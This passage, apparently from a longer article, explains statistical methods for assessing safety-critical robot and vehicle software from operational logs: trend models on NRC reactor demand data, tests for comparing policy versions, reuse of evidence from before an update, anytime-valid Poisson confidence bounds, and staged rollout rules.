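*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes a similar scheme for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. The log records every decision the monitor makes, right or wrong, with the software version, the inputs and the driving conditions. An analyst then restricts the assessment to one slice of operation, such as dry urban daytime driving at 10 to 15 m/s with version 5.2. The paper's main warning is that if a log shows that a failure occurred but not which kind, even an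 analyst who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. In one large road trial that the paper describes, analysts added the weather, lighting and road layout afterwards from synchronized video, but a policy version can't be reconstructed from video.

### A trend in real demands

The rate of demands on a nuclear plant's safety system can drift over time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation gives an example of such a trend, using 63 unplanned demands on the high-pressure coolant injection system at 23 US reactors. This system pumps water into a boiling-water reactor when the normal supply fails.

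| Year | Demands | Reactor-critical-years | Demands per reactor-critical-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 16 | 14.63 | 1.09 |
| 1988 | 10 | 14.15 | 0.71 |
| 1989 | 7 | 15.75 | 0.44 |
| 1990 | 13 | 17.77 | 0.73 |
| 1991 | 9 | 17.11 | 0.53 |
| 1992 | 6 | 17.19 | 0.35 |
| 1993 | 2 | 17.34 | 0.12 |

The chi-squared test for a common rate, applied to years instead of robots, gives X² = 17.0 on six degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.009). That test ignores the order of the years and would give the same result if someone shuffled them. A trend model uses the order. The log-linear model is

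ln λ(t) = a + b·t,

so the rate changes by the same percentage every year. The best fit to these data is b = −0.24, a fall of about 21% a year. The trend test asks how often chance alone would produce a slope this far from zero, and the answer is about 0.0004, so the handbook's example is a clear case of a falling rate. The fitted line leaves only as much scatter as a Poisson process would produce (X² = 4.9 on five degrees of freedom).

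The other common choice is the power-law model,

λ(t) = A·t^c,

in which the rate changes by the same percentage each time the operating time doubles. With c = −0.5, each doubling cuts the rate by about 30%. This suits a system that improves quickly at first and then slowly, such as a new cell whose engineers fix the obvious problems in the first weeks. It needs a meaningful starting time, which the reactor data lack, since 1987 is when the record begins and not when the reactors did.

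The two models can give different estimates of the current rate. With time counted from the start of 1987, the log-linear model gives a rate of 0.25 for 1993 and predicts 0.20 for 1994, while the power law gives 0.35 and predicts 0.32. Neither model is a safe basis for forecasting, because the trend will continue only as long as whatever is causing it.

Ignoring the trend and pooling all seven years is worse. It gives 63 ÷ 113.94, or 0.55 demands per reactor-critical-year, nearly five times the rate observed in 1993. At 0.55, the expected number of demands in 1993 would have been 9.6, and the chance of two or fewer would have been 0.4%. The large total also makes the average look precise, with a 90% interval from 0.44 to 0.68, but the upper bound from 1993 alone is 0.36, below that whole interval. Here the old data make the estimate too high. If the rate had been rising, the same average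 would have concealed the increase.

A plant can run a simple version of the trend test on a single month of logs. If the rate is constant, demands fall evenly over the policy hours, so their average time should be near the midpoint of the period. For n demands in T hours, the standard error of that average is T ÷ √(12n). With 40 demands in 2,000 hours, the standard error is 91 hours, so an average later than about hour 1,150 is evidence of a rising rate at the 5% level. The plant should first split the log at each policy update, because a sudden jump between versions looks much like a gradual trend.

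### Comparing two versions

Suppose the invented plant installs a new version of its policy, which causes 12 policy demands in its first 1,000 hours. The estimated rate has dropped by 40%, from 20 to 12 per 1,000 hours, but the drop might be due to chance.

The usual check is the conditional binomial test. The two versions caused 52 demands in 3,000 hours, of which the new version ran for a third. If the rates were equal, each demand would have had a one in three chance of falling in the new version's hours, whatever the common rate was. The new version's count would then follow a binomial distribution with 52 trials and a probability of 1/3, which has a mean of 17.3. The new version caused 12 demands, and the chance of 12 or fewer is about 7.5%, so the plant can't claim an improvement at the 5% level. At 95% confidence, the new version's rate could still be as much as 6% above the old one's.

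That isn't evidence that the versions are equally good. With 11 demands, the chance would have been 4.8%, and the plant could have announced an improvement on almost the same data. With so few hours, the test would detect a real 40% cut in the rate slightly less than half the time. If the new version continued at 12 per 1,000 hours, another 500 hours would lower the chance to about 4.5%.

Whether the new version is acceptable doesn't depend on how it compares with the old one. Twelve demands in 1,000 hours give a 95% upper bound of 19.4 per 1,000 hours. If the plant's limit is 20 per 1,000 hours, the new version meets it, even though nobody has shown that it is better than the old one.

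The comparison also assumes that nothing else changed. Suppose the robot that had 14 of the 40 demands under the old version was out for repair while the new version ran. The other nine robots averaged only 14.4 demands per 1,000 hours under the old version, so the chance figure rises to about 36%. Most of the apparent improvement would have come from that robot's absence. Running both versions during the same weeks avoids much of this problem, because a new product or a busy month then affects both. Ideally, the robots would also swap versions halfway through.

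### Whether to use the old evidence

After updating its policy, a plant can discard the old version's log, give it less weight or carry it over in full. How much the choice matters depends on how common the events are.

| Weight on the old version's hours | Upper bound for policy demands, per 1,000 hours | Upper bound for overspeed trips, per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 3.0 |
| A quarter | 20.9 | 2.0 |
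| Full | 21.8 | 1.0 |

Evidence from the old version slightly raises the bound for policy demands, because that version did worse. It changes the bound for overspeed trips by a factor of three.

**Discarding the old record** is the simplest option and assumes nothing about the update. One argument for this is that no one knows which behaviour retraining has changed, so a good record may describe movements the arm no longer makes. However, evidence never builds up from one version to the next. A plant that logs 2,000 policy hours a month and updates monthly can never show that any version's rate is below 1.5 per 1,000 hours, even if there are no trips. It also seems wasteful to treat a lightly retrained policy as if it were entirely new.

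**Discounting the old record** fits the common-sense view that it is still relevant, but less so. As with simulated hours, the weight is hard to choose. A plant with a long series of updates can base it on how much the rate changed after each one. Even then, a discount may be unsuitable because it treats each old hour as a fraction of a new one. An update may leave the policy almost unchanged, in which case the old hours deserve nearly full weight, or it may introduce a serious new fault, in which case they deserve none.

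People usually justify carrying over evidence from the old version of a policy by arguing that the new version is probably no worse. Regulators in other fields accept similar arguments. French railway law requires a change to leave the system at least as safe as before, and the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

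Littlewood and colleagues formalized the argument for a system that either succeeds or fails each time it is used. In their model, c is the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. They derive the new system's worst-case expected failure probability after a run of successes, given c and what the assessor knows about the old system. In a robot cell, each work cycle could count as a trial and an overspeed trip as a failure.

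In one of their examples, the old system is expected to fail about 10 times in 10,000 trials. The last column here shows the result if the assessor simply uses the beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one.

| Successes in a row | Worst case, 90% sure it is no worse | Worst case, certain it is no worse | Old system's distribution as the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
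| 10,000 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The figures are expected failures per 10,000 trials. Reusing the old distribution can understate the failure rate even when the new system is certainly no worse than the old one. After 100,000 successes, it gives only a third of the worst-case figure. This is because a guaranteed improvement can turn a bad system into a mediocre one, which is more likely than a bad one to get through a long test without failing. The successes are therefore weaker evidence of a low failure rate than the old distribution implies.

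Doubt about the improvement increases the testing needed even more. With 90% confidence in the improvement, the worst case can't fall below about 0.9 per 10,000, however long the test runs. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that it would take 100,000 successes to support a figure of 1.14 per 10,000, compared with about 40,400 for a classical test at 99% confidence that ignores the old system. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the comparison suggests that an assessor with serious doubts may do better to ignore the old record.

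For a retrained policy, a value for c is hard to justify. Littlewood and colleagues suggest that 50% would be cautious for a bug fix, because programmers succeed more often than they make things worse. With that value, the worst case in the example above would stay between 6 and 7 per 10,000 forever. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a component can be better by its own specification and still make the whole system less reliable. A plant could instead base c on the share of its own past updates that lowered the rate.

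A later paper, *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024), gets more from the old record by combining it with some prior confidence that the system has no faults at all. This helps most soon after a change, when new data are scarce. The assumption could suit a small, well-checked program, but not policy demands, since a policy with 40 of them plainly has faults. Even for overspeed trips, it would need a strong argument.

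For common events such as policy demands, the best default is to leave the old log out of the estimate, because the new version's log becomes informative within weeks. The old log is still useful for comparison. For rare events, the plant can report the bound with and without the old hours, and explain why it thinks the update did not change that behaviour.

### Why daily checks break an ordinary bound

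After an update, engineers will want to check the log every day, but an ordinary 95% bound is valid only for one planned look. Each further look raises the probability that at least one of the bounds will be misleadingly low by chance.

If a policy's true rate is exactly at the limit of 1 demand per 1,000 hours, extending the 3,000-hour test once raises the chance of accepting the policy from 5% to 7.6%. A team that checks the bound continuously would also accept the policy after 6,300 hours with two demands or 7,750 hours with three, which raises the chance to about 11%, and the chance keeps rising for as long as the team keeps checking.

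The same happens when engineers test whether a new version is worse. If they test every day, they will eventually find a "significant" difference even between two identical versions. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, describe this as a known problem in the online experiments that companies run on their products. They instead construct a sequence of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so the experimenter can stop at any time and for any reason. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but one version stays within twice the ordinary width while the amount of data grows 100,000-fold.

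### A bound that stays valid

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, provide such a method for counts of events over time. It works like a bet against a proposed rate. Let L be the number of demands that the proposed rate predicts so far, and n the number observed. A gambler who thinks the true rate is r times as high would see a stake of 1 grow to

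rⁿ × e^(−(r − 1)L).

If the proposed rate is right, this bet is fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Since nobody knows r, the method spreads the stake over all possible values using a gamma distribution with an average of 1. A parameter φ sets how tightly the bets cluster around 1. Averaging gives the total value of the stake,

M(n, L) = φ^φ × Γ(φ + n) × e^L ÷ [Γ(φ) × (φ + L)^(φ + n)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. By a theorem known as Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its original value. The 95% interval therefore consists of every L for which M is at most 20. Dividing both ends by the policy hours T turns it into an interval for the rate.

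With φ = 1, the formula becomes n! × e^L ÷ (1 + L)^(n + 1). If there have been no demands, the upper end solves e^L = 20 × (1 + L), which gives L = 4.74. The bound is therefore 4.74 ÷ T, compared with 3.00 ÷ T for one planned look. It happens to equal the ordinary bound for a log with one demand, so allowing looks at any time raises the bound here as much as one extra demand would.

| Log | Bound for one planned look, per 1,000 hours | Bound under continuous checking, per 1,000 hours |
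|---|---|---|
| No demands in 1,000 hours | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| 12 in 1,000 hours (new version) | 19.4 | 25.7 |
| 40 in 2,000 hours (old version) | 26.0 | 31.8 |

Part of the extra width arises because the method also gives a lower limit, and the two ends share the 5%.

The guarantee still holds if the rate varies over time, for instance between day and night shifts, but the interval is then for the average rate so far. If a policy rarely triggered its safety functions for 2,000 hours and began triggering them more often last week, the average will rise slowly. The method also assumes that demands are independent, so a burst from one bad batch of parts can push the interval too high. Plant staff must choose φ before they see the data.

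Lindon and Kallus also give a test for whether two streams of events have the same rate. For two versions with equal hours and φ = 1, it calculates

E = A! × B! × e^(A + B) ÷ [1 + (A + B)/2]^(A + B + 2),

where A and B are the two counts. The plant can conclude that the rates differ as soon as E reaches 20, and if they are in fact equal, the chance of ever reaching that conclusion is at most 5%. If one version has no demands, the other needs nine. If one has 10, the other needs 33. A single planned test for a difference in either direction would need only six and 23.

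One example of the test's use is a real software update at a streaming company. Programmers had rewritten some Android code to make playback faster and reduce errors, but the new version contained a bug that crashed playback. Calls to customer support rose sharply among users who had received the update, and the test detected the difference almost at once. Detection would be slower in a robot plant, because ten robots produce far fewer events than a streaming service's customers do.

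The formula for E requires equal hours for both versions. The same paper describes an earlier test by Lindon and a co-author that uses only which version each new demand comes from. With equal hours and equal rates, the chance that a demand comes from the new version is one half. If the new version runs on two of ten similar robots, the plant can adapt the test by changing that chance to one fifth.

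### A staged rollout

With these bounds, a plant can introduce a new version gradually and withdraw it if it does badly. The hypothetical plant could start with two robots, then move to five and then to all ten, following a rule written in advance.

- **Roll back** if the lower end of the continuous 95% interval for the new version rises above 20 demands per 1,000 hours.
- **Move to five robots** when the upper end falls below 40.
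- **Move to all ten** when the upper end falls below 26, the old version's own upper bound.

Engineers don't need to calculate M every morning, because the rollback rule reduces to a short table.

| Hours on the new version | Demands expected at 20 per 1,000 hours | Roll back if demands reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 |
| 200 | 4 | 12 |
| 400 | 8 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 36 |

If the new version's true rate is 20 or lower, the chance that this rule ever withdraws it is at most 5%, however long the rollout lasts. If its rate is 60, it will cause about 12 demands in 200 hours, which two robots log in about two weeks. Detecting a rate of 30 would typically take much longer, about 2,500 hours. The rule therefore protects against a badly broken version but not against a somewhat worse one. A plant that wants more protection can set a lower limit or accept more false alarms.

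Moving to five robots requires 119 hours with no demands, 180 with one, 232 with two or 280 with three. The version with 12 demands in 1,000 hours would just qualify for all ten robots, with an upper end of 25.7. If it had three demands in its first 280 hours, the two early stages would last about six weeks in total. Installing it on all ten robots at once would have produced the same 1,000 hours in two weeks, but would have exposed every worker in the plant to an untested version.

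The choice of the first two robots can skew the result. If one is the robot that caused 14 demands in the old version's month, the plant may roll back a new version that has not changed the rate. Almost any version would look good on two of the robots with the fewest demands. The plant should pick a pair whose combined rate under the old version was close to the fleet's, and check the result again when the new version reaches the other cells.

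Waiting for demand counts is too slow for the most serious events, so a single contact with a person or a single late stop should trigger a rollback. For events like these, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) offers a way to decide how fast a fleet may grow. The paper defines the confidence horizon as how much longer the fleet can operate before the chance of a mishap exceeds an accepted level. Each period without a mishap extends the horizon and so permits more operation.

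In a simplified calculation that treats all rates as equally plausible beforehand, the probability of getting through another t hours after T hours without a mishap is T ÷ (T + t). For a 90% chance, t can be at most a ninth of T. After 18,000 hours without a contact, that is 2,000 hours, which ten robots would use up in a month and twenty in two weeks. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid assuming that all rates are equally plausible.

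According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), Bishop and colleagues think some such process is inevitable because claims of safety have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. One objection is that people near the first robots bear that risk while the plant collects its evidence. A low accepted risk and an independent safety function reduce this problem but do not remove it. Bishop and colleagues place a self-moving factory crane among the easier cases, because it does a well-understood job in a protected space and its makers are under less pressure to change it quickly. A robot arm with a learned policy may also have a protected space, but frequent retraining removes much of the advantage of slow change, since each new version may require the horizon to start again from zero.

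Frequent updates also lead to more false alarms. If each version has a 5% chance of a false rollback, a plant that updates monthly could have up to a 46% chance of at least one in a year. The plant can set a lower chance for each version, which makes bad versions slower to detect, or accept an occasional unnecessary rollback. Accepting the rollback often does less harm, because the plant returns to a version with a known record. New hours on that version can be added to its earlier ones, provided that the products, fields and staff haven't changed.
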